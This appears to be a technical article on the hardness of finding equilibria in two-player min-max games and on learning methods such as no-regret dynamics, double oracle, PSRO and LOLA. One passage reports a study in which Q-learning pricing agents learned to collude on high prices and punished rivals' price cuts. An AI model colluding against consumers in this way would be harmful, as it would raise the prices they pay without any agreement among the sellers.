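When two players with opposing objectives take turns improving their own payoffs, they can end up in a cycle. In matching pennies, for example, Row's payoff alternates between 1 and −1.

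Even when a path never loops, $f$ can alternate between the same values for the path's whole length. If the minimiser lowers $f$ by 1 and the maximiser raises it by 1 in each round, $f$ is the same after a million rounds as at the start. Its value therefore can't be used to determine whether the path ends in two moves or $2^{300}$. Loops alone wouldn't make the problem hard, because an algorithm could detect a loop and try something else.

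To turn this into a proof, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had to hide an exponentially long path inside the space of strategies. A query off the path must reveal almost nothing about where the path ends, and a query on the path must reveal little more than the next move. The construction would not work for a single learner, because its loss would have to decrease along the whole path.

### From Sperner's lemma to a game

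MIT's lectures sketch the proof with Sperner's lemma, which concerns a large triangle divided into many small ones. The large triangle's three corners are coloured red, yellow and blue. Small-triangle corners along each side of the large triangle may take only the colours of that side's two ends, and those inside may take any of the three. The lemma guarantees that at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours.

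The proof follows walks through the small triangles. A door is a small edge with one red and one yellow end. A small triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other small triangle has two or none. On the outside of the large triangle, doors occur only on the red–yellow side, and their number is odd because the colour has to change an odd number of times between the red corner and the yellow one. Each walk enters through an outside door and leaves each small triangle by its other door, if there is one. A walk that comes back out uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk has to stop inside, and it can stop only in a triangle with all three colours.

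The lectures turn this walk into a game in which the maximiser picks a small triangle and the minimiser picks an edge. The payoff is 1 if the edge is the triangle's entrance and −1 if it is the exit. Each door on the walk is the exit of one triangle and the entrance of the next, so when the minimiser has picked an exit, the maximiser gains by moving to the next triangle. The minimiser then gains by switching to that triangle's exit. The payoff alternates between 1 and −1 until the players reach a three-coloured triangle, which has no exit for the minimiser to choose. Neither player can improve there, so it is a local equilibrium.

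This sketch omits how to set the payoffs away from the walk without creating extra equilibria, and how to make the function smooth. The published proof uses a variant called BiSperner. Each point of a square grid carries one arrow pointing left or right and another pointing up or down, and arrows on the boundary point inwards. At least one cell then has all four directions among the arrows at its corners. If the arrows show which way a continuous map moves each point, that cell contains an approximate fixed point of the map.

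The players now choose points $x$ and $y$ in the square, and the function is

$$f(x,y) = a_1(x)\,(y_1 - x_1) + a_2(x)\,(y_2 - x_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ smoothly blend the arrows at the corners of the cell that contains $x$, with 1 for right or up and −1 for left or down. Suppose all four corners point right, so that $a_1 = 1$. Then the maximiser gains by increasing $y_1$ and the minimiser gains by increasing $x_1$, so the cell contains no equilibrium. An equilibrium can exist only in a cell whose corner arrows include all four directions.

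But moving $x$ also changes the blend $a_2$, which affects $f$ in proportion to the gap between $y_2$ and $x_2$. A large gap could cancel the minimiser's reason to move right and create a false equilibrium. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis therefore require the two players to stay within a twelfth of a cell's width of each other in each coordinate. The slope that pushes the minimiser to the right is then at least ½. This constraint can't hold both players back at once, because only one of them can be ahead.

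With two parameters per player, this game is hard only if $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small, since otherwise an algorithm could search a fine grid. The full theorem uses many parameters and a much more elaborate blending method.

### Removing the joint constraint

Some real games have joint constraints, for example when two firms share a pipeline with limited capacity. Games between two neural networks usually don't, because the values allowed for one network's parameters don't depend on the other's.

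The 2021 proof needs the joint constraint because its function is linear in $y$, and algorithms can efficiently solve games with independent constraints when $f$ is concave in $y$. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that joint constraints can make games PPAD-hard even when the function is linear in each player's choice, a case that is easy with independent constraints. For five years, the 2021 theorem therefore left open the case of independent constraints, which is the most relevant to machine learning.

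*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the main question by proving that finding an approximate first-order local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each parameter can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

A reward for staying close cannot simply replace the constraint, because in a zero-sum game, rewarding one player for closeness drives the other away. This happens in the distance game, where player 2 chases and player 1 flees. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead combined two PPAD-hard problems. The first is a circuit of logic gates, in which the players are far apart at a gate whose output is 1 and close together at a gate whose output is 0. A gate can fail only if the players are close together when they should be far apart. Their common position then solves the second problem, which is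 embedded in the gate. Every local equilibrium therefore solves at least one of the two problems.

Each gate also disturbs the players' incentives at the gates that feed into it. The construction therefore contains $n$ copies of each gate's variables, each with a different built-in correction. The disturbance grows only in proportion to $\log n$, while the corrections can cover a wider range, so in some copy the correction nearly cancels the disturbance.

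The February result assumes that PPAD problems have no fast algorithms, and it gives no bound on queries. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved a query bound without that assumption. Any algorithm that sees only values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in $d$ on some games, even with unlimited time to compute between queries. The bound holds when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially as $d$ grows, but it doesn't cover a tolerance that stays fixed while the networks grow. It has the form $2^{d^c}$ for an unspecified positive constant $c$, so it doesn't give the size at which a game becomes impractical.

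The problem stays hard even without the complicated functions used in these two proofs. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (June 2026) showed that it is still PPAD-hard when $f$ is a sum of products of at most two different parameters and each parameter appears in at most three terms. The same proof covers contests between two teams whose members share a payoff but can change their strategies only one at a time.

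The gradient of such a function is linear, so if the parameters had no limits, one could look for a point of zero gradient by solving linear equations. The hard part is working out which parameters should be 0, which should be 1 and which should be in between.

The October paper, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026), covers the smallest case, in which each player has a single parameter between 0 and 1. It proves that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ value and gradient queries in the worst case, so making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller raises the minimum about tenfold. A single learner with one parameter needs only about seven more queries for the same improvement, because it can repeatedly halve the interval.

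For algorithms that can read the program for $f$, Kalavasis and colleagues proved hardness for CLS, the class of problems in PPAD whose solutions also exist because some quantity keeps improving. Gradient descent on a single loss is among the hardest problems in CLS when the required accuracy is extremely high. Two opposed players with one parameter each therefore face a problem at least as hard as gradient descent at that accuracy, but nobody has shown that it is as hard as every problem in PPAD.

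### A method that always arrives

An algorithm can be guaranteed to find a local equilibrium eventually, even though the search may be slow. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, STON'R, that converges in two-player zero-sum games with independent limits on each parameter, under three technical conditions that exclude degenerate cases.

STON'R starts in a corner and deals with the parameters in a fixed order. A parameter is satisfied if its slope is zero or if it sits at a limit and the player controlling it would gain only by moving it past that limit. The method moves the current parameter until it is satisfied and adjusts the earlier ones to keep them satisfied. If this becomes impossible, it goes back to an earlier parameter.

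An example is the $xy$ game with a small quadratic penalty on each player's own parameter. The losses are $xy + 0.05x^2$ and $-xy + 0.05y^2$, and both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

1. From $(-1, -1)$, the method increases $x$ to its limit of 1, because the first agent gains all the way.
2. It then increases $y$. At $y = -0.1$ the first agent's slope reaches zero, and any further increase would make that agent want to leave the limit.
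3. From there the method moves along the line $y = -0.1x$, where the first agent's slope stays at zero. At the origin the second agent's slope is zero too, and the method stops.

No quantity improves steadily along this route, and the number of satisfied parameters can fall. STON'R converges for the same reason the walk through the rooms ends. Each stage has at most one successor and one predecessor, the first stage has no predecessor, and the number of stages is finite.

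In two test games with one parameter per player, STON'R reached the equilibrium from its starting corner. Plain gradient training and extragradient cycled in the first game and reached the equilibrium in the second only if they started near it.

The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the route can be, and according to MIT's lectures, the hardness results rule out polynomial time in general. STON'R also needs second derivatives and handles parameters one by one, which would be very slow for a large network. Reaching a first-order local equilibrium also does not ensure a good outcome. In the distance game, both players start at −1, where their slopes are zero, so STON'R stops at once and player 1 gets 0, its worst possible payoff.

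### Worst cases and neural networks

These hardness results all describe the worst case within a class of games. A developer has to solve only one particular game, which may be much easier. Potential games and strongly monotone games are easier than the worst case, as are games in which $f$ is concave in the maximiser's parameters. For the latter, Bernasconi and colleagues cite methods that need a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. MIT's lectures recommend looking for more structure of this kind.

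Deep learning gives a reason to be cautious about drawing practical conclusions from worst-case results. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex loss is also intractable, yet gradient descent trains very good models by aiming for a local minimum, which is easier to find. The 2021 theorem and its successors show that with two players, even the corresponding local equilibrium is hard to find in the worst case. They don't show how often real games resemble the worst case.

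Gradient training can cycle because of a fault in the method, even when the equilibrium is easy to compute. Plain gradient training circles in the $xy$ game, for example, though anybody can find the equilibrium by hand. The instability of GAN training therefore isn't conclusive evidence of hardness either, although Bernasconi and Castiglioni present hardness as a fundamental reason for such failures.

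The hardness results also assume limits on the parameters, so they don't directly apply to the many networks trained without hard limits. When no parameter is at its limit, a first-order local equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a point where the whole gradient of $f$ is zero. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis note that such points are easy to find approximately if the parameters can take any value and $f$ is bounded. Gradient descent on $f$ is enough, with both players' parameters updated to decrease $f$, even the maximiser's.

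However, that shortcut is of no practical use. In the version of matching pennies with one-parameter networks, Row's utility is $\tanh(\theta/2)\tanh(\phi/2)$. If both networks adjust their parameters to lower it, Row ends up showing one side of the coin almost every time while Column shows the other. Row loses nearly every round, yet both slopes are almost zero, so the pair passes the first-order test. The test is easy to pass here only because it requires nothing beyond near-zero slopes.

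The results do rule out any optimiser that is guaranteed to find a first-order local equilibrium quickly in every smooth two-player game with limits on the parameters, unless it uses more than values and gradients and PPAD problems also turn out to be easy. Games with more players or partly shared interests are no easier in general, since they include two-player zero-sum games as special cases. The same limit applies to methods designed for multi-agent learning, so any fast method with a guarantee must either exploit the structure of a narrower class of games or aim at a different kind of solution.

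## Solutions that learning algorithms can reach

The hardness results apply to algorithms that must return one joint strategy. When agents learn over many rounds, their play across all the rounds taken together can be an equilibrium even if their play in any single round is not.

### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose several agents play $T$ rounds with joint strategies $x^1, \dots, x^T$, and let $\sigma$ be the distribution that picks one of these rounds at random. If agent $i$ had played a fixed strategy $x_i'$ throughout, its average gain would have been

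$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(x_i', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x^t)\big] \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T}$$

The bound holds because external regret is the value of this sum for the best fixed strategy. If every agent's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to one strategy, so $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$. The argument holds without concave utilities. Greenwald and Jafari showed in 2003 that it also works for Φ-equilibria if regret compares each strategy $x_i^t$ with its changed version $\phi(x_i^t)$.

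In a two-player zero-sum game the record also gives a Nash equilibrium. Let $v$ be player 1's average payoff, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the mixed strategies that draw each player's move from a random round, independently of the other's. Player 1's low regret means that no fixed strategy $x'$ earns more than $v + \varepsilon$ against $\bar y$. Player 2's low regret means that nothing it plays against $\bar x$ holds player 1 below $v - \varepsilon$. Together these give

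$$u_1(\bar x, \bar y) \ge v - \varepsilon \ge u_1(x', \bar y) - 2\varepsilon$$

and the same holds for player 2. The average strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium with error $2\varepsilon$, the bound that MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, states. Poker programs that learn by minimising regret rely on this fact.

In general-sum games, averaging each agent's play separately can destroy the equilibrium that the agents reached together. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, tie a third of the time and average −2. Learning agents can instead produce a record of play spread evenly over the six outcomes that aren't ties, which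 gives each an average of 0. But if each agent then drew independently from its own past moves, they would again tie a third of the time and average −2, so they need a shared signal to keep the higher average.

### Why gradient descent has low regret

The remaining problem is to find a learning rule with low regret. *Online gradient descent* is gradient descent on a loss that changes every round. Here, the loss changes because the other agents keep changing their strategies. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, provided utilities are concave.

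Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the agent's utility in round $t$, and let $x^*$ be any fixed strategy. A gradient step of size $\eta$, projected back into the strategy set if necessary, gives

$$\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \le \|x_t-x^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(x^*-x_t) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

If the utility is concave, $g_t\cdot(x^*-x_t)$ is at least as large as the amount by which $x^*$ would have beaten $x_t$ in that round. So whenever the agent does much worse than $x^*$ would have done, its step also takes it closer to $x^*$, and it can't keep getting closer forever. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two strategies and $G$ the longest possible gradient. Adding up the rounds gives

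$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2} = DG\sqrt T \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt T}$$

In the $xy$ game with both parameters between −1 and 1, $D$ is 2 and $G$ is 1, so 40,000 rounds are enough to bring regret per round down to 0.01. The agents may still be circling by then, because the guarantee covers only the average of their play, not where they are in the last round.

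Without concavity, the argument fails and the result can fail too. In the distance game, gradient training starting from 0.5 and 0.2 takes both players to 1, where player 1's payoff is 0. Always playing −1 would have given player 1 almost 4 per round from then on, so its regret per round approaches 4.

### A finite list of permitted changes

Cai, Daskalakis, Luo, Wei and Zheng avoid this failure in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* by comparing an agent's play only with what it would become under each of a finite list $\Phi$ of permitted changes. The changes may be large, and the utilities may have any shape if they stay between 0 and 1. In each round, every agent does the following.

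1. It keeps a weight for each permitted change, with equal weights at the start.
2. It begins at a fixed strategy and applies randomly drawn changes one after another, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. This produces a chain of $h$ strategies.
3. It picks one strategy from the chain at random and plays it.
4. It works out what each permitted change to that strategy would have earned, and raises the weights of the changes that would have earned more.

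The last step uses Hedge, a standard rule that multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the payoff. Hedge ensures that, over many rounds, no single change does much better than a change drawn at random according to the weights. A randomly drawn change does hardly better than no change, because applying one more random change to a random member of the chain only moves it one place along. The payoffs between the two ends of the chain therefore cancel, and the average gain is at most $1/h$.

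With $h = \sqrt T$, the agent's Φ-regret is at most

$$8\sqrt{T\big(\log|\Phi| + \log(1/\beta)\big)}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. An earlier method by Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi (2007) required an exactly balanced distribution in every round, which may be intractable to find. The chain only needs a random sample from an approximately balanced one.

In the distance game with the same three permitted changes, after the first strategy in a chain, player 1's strategies are all 1 or −1 and player 2's are all 0. When chains are long, the players nearly always play these numbers, and player 1's average payoff approaches 1.

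For two agents with two permitted changes each, an error of 0.05 and a 99% success probability, the bound requires about 153,000 rounds. With a million changes per agent, it requires only about 489,000, but each round takes far more computation. If $\Phi$ contains all sufficiently regular changes, Cai and colleagues can still cover it with a fine grid, but the error then shrinks only as $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, cutting the error to a tenth takes a trillion times as many rounds.

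### Small changes and their limits

An infinite set of possible changes to an agent's strategy is manageable if each change is small. If the utility's gradient changes no faster than $L$, a linear approximation of the utility is off by at most $\delta^2L/2$ within a distance $\delta$. The agent can therefore treat its utility as linear for changes of that size, and the regret argument for concave utilities applies with this extra error.

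Cai and colleagues prove that plain online gradient descent works for two families, *interpolations* and *projections*. An interpolation moves every strategy a small fraction of the way towards the same fixed strategy. A projection adds the same short vector to every strategy and returns any result outside the strategy set to the nearest point inside. If all agents use gradient descent, their record becomes an equilibrium against either family with error $\varepsilon + \delta^2L/2$ after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For projections, the optimistic gradient method takes only about $1/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ rounds. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller thus takes 10,000 times as many rounds with gradient descent and about 460 times as many with the optimistic method.

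Finding a single joint strategy that is a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard at the same level of error. The $xy$ game gives some intuition for why a record is easier to find. Agents circling the origin are never at an equilibrium, but their slopes average out to zero over a full circle, so no constant push in one direction would have helped either of them. The loop is therefore an acceptable record, even though an algorithm looking for a single point would have failed.

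Gradient descent doesn't keep regret low against every family of small changes. A "beam" change moves the strategy in a fixed direction and stops where it hits the edge of the strategy set, whereas a projection would slide along the edge. On some sequences of linear losses in a square, gradient descent's regret against beam changes grows in proportion to $\delta T$. Cai and colleagues leave open whether another efficient method would succeed.

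The error of order $\delta^2$ is also hard to improve. If $\Phi$ contains all changes of length up to $\delta$, reaching an error that shrinks faster than $\delta^2$ is NP-hard, even with a single agent. It remains NP-hard if $\Phi$ contains only the interpolations and one extra change.

### Proximal regret

In 2025 the same five researchers found that gradient descent had been meeting a stronger standard all along. *Proximal regret*, which they define in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, compares each strategy $x$ with

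$$\mathrm{prox}_f(x) \in \arg\min_{x'}\Big\{f(x') + \tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2\Big\}$$

for a function $f$ of the analyst's choice. If $f$ is zero at one strategy and infinite everywhere else, the change always leads to that strategy, and proximal regret is ordinary external regret. A linear $f$ gives the projections. In one dimension, a change qualifies as long as it never reverses the order of two strategies.

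When utilities are concave, gradient descent's proximal regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$ for all such functions at once, the same bound as for external regret. The proof is the same as before, except that it tracks the minimum value of the expression in braces, known as the Moreau envelope, instead of the squared distance to $x^*$. Each step lowers this value by at least $\eta$ times the round's regret, up to an error of at most $\eta^2G^2/2$, and the total decrease is at most $D^2/2$.

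When agents with concave utilities all use gradient descent, they therefore reach a *proximal correlated equilibrium*, which is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium. For non-concave utilities, the result again covers only changes up to length $\delta$, with the same extra error of $\delta^2L/2$. Reaching a full correlated equilibrium remains intractable in general. Even in games with several moves, any method that withstands every possible change needs a number of rounds exponential in either the number of parameters or $1/\varepsilon$.

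### The double-oracle algorithm

Another approach builds up a short list of strategies for each player. H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double-oracle algorithm for two-player zero-sum games in 2003. An *oracle* here is any routine that returns a best response. Each round has three steps.

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only the strategies on their lists.
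2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, searching the full strategy set.
3. Stop if neither best response improves on the equilibrium. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and repeat.

In the distance game, let both players start at 1, where gradient training gets stuck.

| Round | Player 1's list | Player 2's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Player 1's payoff | Addition |
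|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both play 1 | 0 | −1 for player 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1 | Player 1 plays −1, player 2 plays 1 | 4 | −1 for player 2 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Both mix evenly | 2 | 0 for player 2 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 | Player 1 mixes evenly, player 2 plays 0 | 1 | None |

The algorithm stops at the game's mixed equilibrium, but the small game in round 4 has other equilibria. If player 1 instead played 1 with probability 0.6, player 2 could reduce its loss by 0.04 by moving to 0.2, and the algorithm would continue.

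In a finite game the algorithm always stops, because every unfinished round adds at least one new strategy, but it may have to list nearly all the strategies first. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) describe a game in which each player picks a number and the player with the larger one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly 1. The best response to any number below the maximum is the next number up, so the lists grow by one number at a time until they reach the maximum. If the players enter their numbers as 30 binary digits, the rules remain short, but from a random start the algorithm needs on the order of a billion rounds. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in very large games.

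### Infinite games and Littlestone dimension

This process would never end without a largest number. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias et al., 2023) works out which infinite games avoid that problem. In its version of the process, the players take turns adding strategies that shift the small game's value in their own favour. The algorithm stops when a turn shifts the value by at most $\varepsilon$.

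If the turns continued forever, they would produce two endless lists of mixed strategies, in which each new strategy does well against all those the opponent had already listed. These lists would form an endless copy of "guess the larger number", so the algorithm stops if the game contains only short copies.

*Littlestone dimension* is one way to measure this. In a win-or-lose game, your opponent secretly fixes a strategy. Somebody then names your possible strategies one at a time, and you predict whether each would win, learning the answer after every guess. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the hardest sequence of questions can force on the best possible predictor. If the opponent's strategy is a hidden number between 1 and 1,000, questions that always halve the remaining range can force about nine mistakes, and the number of mistakes has no limit if there is no largest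 number.

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the algorithm always stops at an approximate equilibrium, but the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the dimension. We should expect some growth of this kind, since a dimension of nine can correspond to a list of about a thousand numbers. For payoffs other than win and loss, Assos and colleagues use a related dimension that ignores differences smaller than $\varepsilon$. This dimension is finite for continuous payoffs on closed, bounded strategy sets, because a fine enough grid approximates the game, but the resulting bound may be far too large to be useful.

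Assos and colleagues also extend the method to more than two agents by setting up an artificial zero-sum game. One player proposes a joint strategy, and the other names an agent and an alternative strategy for that agent. The second player's payoff is what the agent would gain by switching. If a mixed strategy for the first player holds this gain to zero, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game.

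### Neural networks as best responses

Nobody can calculate exact best responses for neural networks. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced them with trained networks, which now make up the lists. They called the method *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). In each round, reinforcement learning trains a new network against opponents drawn at random from the current mixture. Simulated matches between the networks then fill in the payoff table of the small game, and a solver computes a new mixture from it.

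The opponents don't learn while the new network trains, so its environment is fixed and ordinary single-agent methods apply. In the distance game, for example, if player 2 stays at 1 instead of chasing, plain gradient steps take a new player 1 from 0.5 to −1.

If the new network trains only against the opponents' latest networks, which are still learning, the result is independent learning. If it trains against all their past networks with equal probability, the result is the classical method of fictitious play.

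PSRO has no guarantee comparable to the one for finite games with exact best responses. Reinforcement learning may fail to find a good response, as *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out, so a lack of improvement doesn't prove that the mixture is an equilibrium. The matches also take a lot of computation. Three agents with 50 networks each need a table of 125,000 combinations, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the main computational burden. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory concentrates on two-player zero-sum games and doesn't carry over to others. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in general-sum games, new networks can become too specialised in one of several equilibria. To counter this, they give every network on the list some minimum probability.

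### How weak the guarantees are

External regret compares an agent only with strategies that never change, so it can miss obvious mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors with costly ties, suppose one agent plays scissors while the other plays paper, and they swap every round. Each averages 0. Each also has zero external regret, because no fixed action would do better (always playing rock, for example, would also average 0). Yet an agent would gain 2 each time it played rock instead of paper.

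The record can even consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, as *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows. In the café example, suppose both friends now throw away 0.1 every time and always meet, alternating between the two cafés. Each averages 0.9 but would earn only 0.5 by going to the same café every day without wasting anything, so neither has any regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that no-regret algorithms can play strictly dominated strategies in every round, even while their record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at the fast rate of $1/T$.

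Defenders can reply that the algorithms in this theorem were chosen to produce the bad outcome. Common rules such as Hedge are *mean-based*, which means they give almost no probability to an action that would have earned far less than another over the past rounds. After 1,000 rounds, going to a café and wasting 0.1 points each time is 100 points behind going to the same café without waste, whatever the other friend did, so a mean-based learner stops wasting points. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves more generally that when both players in a finite two-player game are mean-based, neither ends up using an action that is sometimes worse and never better than some alternative against the moves the other player actually makes.

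Gradient descent minimizes proximal regret, so it avoids some bad coarse correlated equilibria. In first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, some coarse correlated equilibria are inefficient even if three bidders share the highest value. Every proximal correlated equilibrium of those auctions is efficient, so bidders that learn by gradient descent avoid this inefficiency. In other games, however, proximal correlated equilibria can still include strictly dominated strategies.

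The most widely applicable reply is to choose a better set of changes $\Phi$, though the designer has to think of those changes first. Adding "go to the same café but keep the 0.1" rules out the wasteful arrangement, and adding "play rock instead of paper" rules out the alternating one.

Guarantees against small changes have a similar gap. In the distance game, they can leave player 1 with nothing when a jump to the other end would earn it 4. A designer who suspects this can add the jump to a finite list. For networks with billions of parameters, nobody can list all the promising jumps in advance, but a designer can look for some by training new networks against frozen opponents, as PSRO does. If none of the new networks does better, that is evidence, but not proof, that the agents' current play is hard to improve on.

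## How the model of the agents changes the outcome

PSRO freezes the opponents while each new network trains. In most other settings the other agents keep learning, so every training rule makes some assumption about how they will react. Changing that assumption can turn mutual defection into cooperation even if the payoffs stay the same.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is a prisoner's dilemma that the same two agents play repeatedly. In each round, either agent can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

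| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Row: cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row: defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. Over many rounds, an agent can respond to what the other did before. A *tit-for-tat* agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last action. If two such agents care enough about future rounds, neither gains by defecting, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Constant defection by both agents is another, and there are infinitely many more.

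*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a condition for when cooperating more often raises an agent's payoff. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent cooperates and $q$ after it defects. The difference $r = p - q$ is the opponent's *reciprocity*. If the agent cooperates more often, the opponent's rate of cooperation changes by $r$ times as much. Each extra act of cooperation directly lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by $2r$ on average through the opponent's response, so the agent gains only if $r$ is above one half.

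A *naive learner* treats its opponent's current strategy as fixed and follows the gradient of its own payoff. Randomly chosen opponents have an average reciprocity of zero, so a naive learner usually begins by cooperating less. It also has no reason to become reciprocal itself, because the benefit of reciprocity comes from teaching the opponent to cooperate, and a naive learner assumes that the opponent isn't learning.

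Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The pairs ended up averaging 0.02 per round, almost the same as constant defection. (Foerster and colleagues subtract 2 from every payoff, so their own figure is −1.98. The results below use the scale in the table.)

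### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Learners that treat other agents as part of a fixed environment don't always get low payoffs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated sellers repeatedly set prices in a standard economic model of competition between a few firms. Each seller used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each action in each situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others.

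The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. After a cut, they charged low prices for a limited time and then gradually raised them again. The result also held when the sellers' costs differed, when demand varied and when there were more sellers.

Such punishment works because it can make a price cut less profitable than keeping the price high. Suppose each of two shops earns 3 a week when both charge a high price, 1 when both charge a low price, and 5 when it alone charges a low price. If one shop cuts its price and both shops then charge a low price for two weeks, the shop that cut first earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over the three weeks, instead of the 9 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

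Foerster and colleagues' naive learners and these sellers make the same assumption about other agents but reach opposite results, so the learning rule and the details of the game matter too. A designer who wants competitive prices would prefer the sellers to defect.

### Anticipating the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues' own method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), has each agent assume that its opponent is about to take one naive gradient step. Let $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the two agents' expected payoffs. Agent 1 expects agent 2 to move by $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, and tries to maximise its payoff after that move:

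$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \Delta\theta_2\cdot\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

Agent 1's strategy affects which changes pay for agent 2, so $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$, with the last gradient held constant, gives the direction of agent 1's update:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

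The first term is the naive gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ is the change in agent 2 that would help agent 1 most, and the matrix measures how agent 1's parameters alter agent 2's own gradient.

For example, let agent 2 cooperate with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $q$ after a defection and $q + r$ after cooperation, so in the long run it cooperates with probability $q + ry$. The average payoffs per round are

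$$V_1 = 2y - (q + ry), \qquad V_2 = 2(q + ry) - y$$

Agent 1's naive slope in $r$ is $-y$, so a naive agent 1 becomes less reciprocal. But agent 2's slope in $y$ is $2r - 1$, which rises by 2 for each unit of $r$, and each unit of $y$ is worth $2 - r$ to agent 1. LOLA's slope in $r$ is therefore

$$-y + 2\eta(2 - r)$$

With $y = 0.1$, $r = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, LOLA's slope in $r$ is 0.3, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal. Once $r$ passes one half, agent 2 learns to cooperate. LOLA's slope in $q$ stays at −1, because cooperating unconditionally doesn't change agent 2's incentives.

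*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes between anticipating an opponent's step and shaping it. An agent that only anticipated the step would use the naive slope evaluated at agent 2's next value of $y$. That slope is never positive, so the agent would not learn to reciprocate.

Shaping also requires repeated play. In the one-shot game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent gains more by defecting when the other cooperates more, so LOLA's correction pushes both further towards defection.

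In the repeated game, LOLA pairs averaged a payoff of 0.94 per round. They played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for naive pairs. In another experiment, Foerster and colleagues matched different learning rules against each other. The table lists the average payoff to the rule in the left column. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent uses LOLA.

| Learning rule | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
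|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Second-order LOLA | 0.54 | 0.83 |

If both agents use LOLA, neither would gain by switching to either of the other two learning rules. But Foerster and colleagues expect that a rule outside these three, such as a global search, could exploit LOLA.

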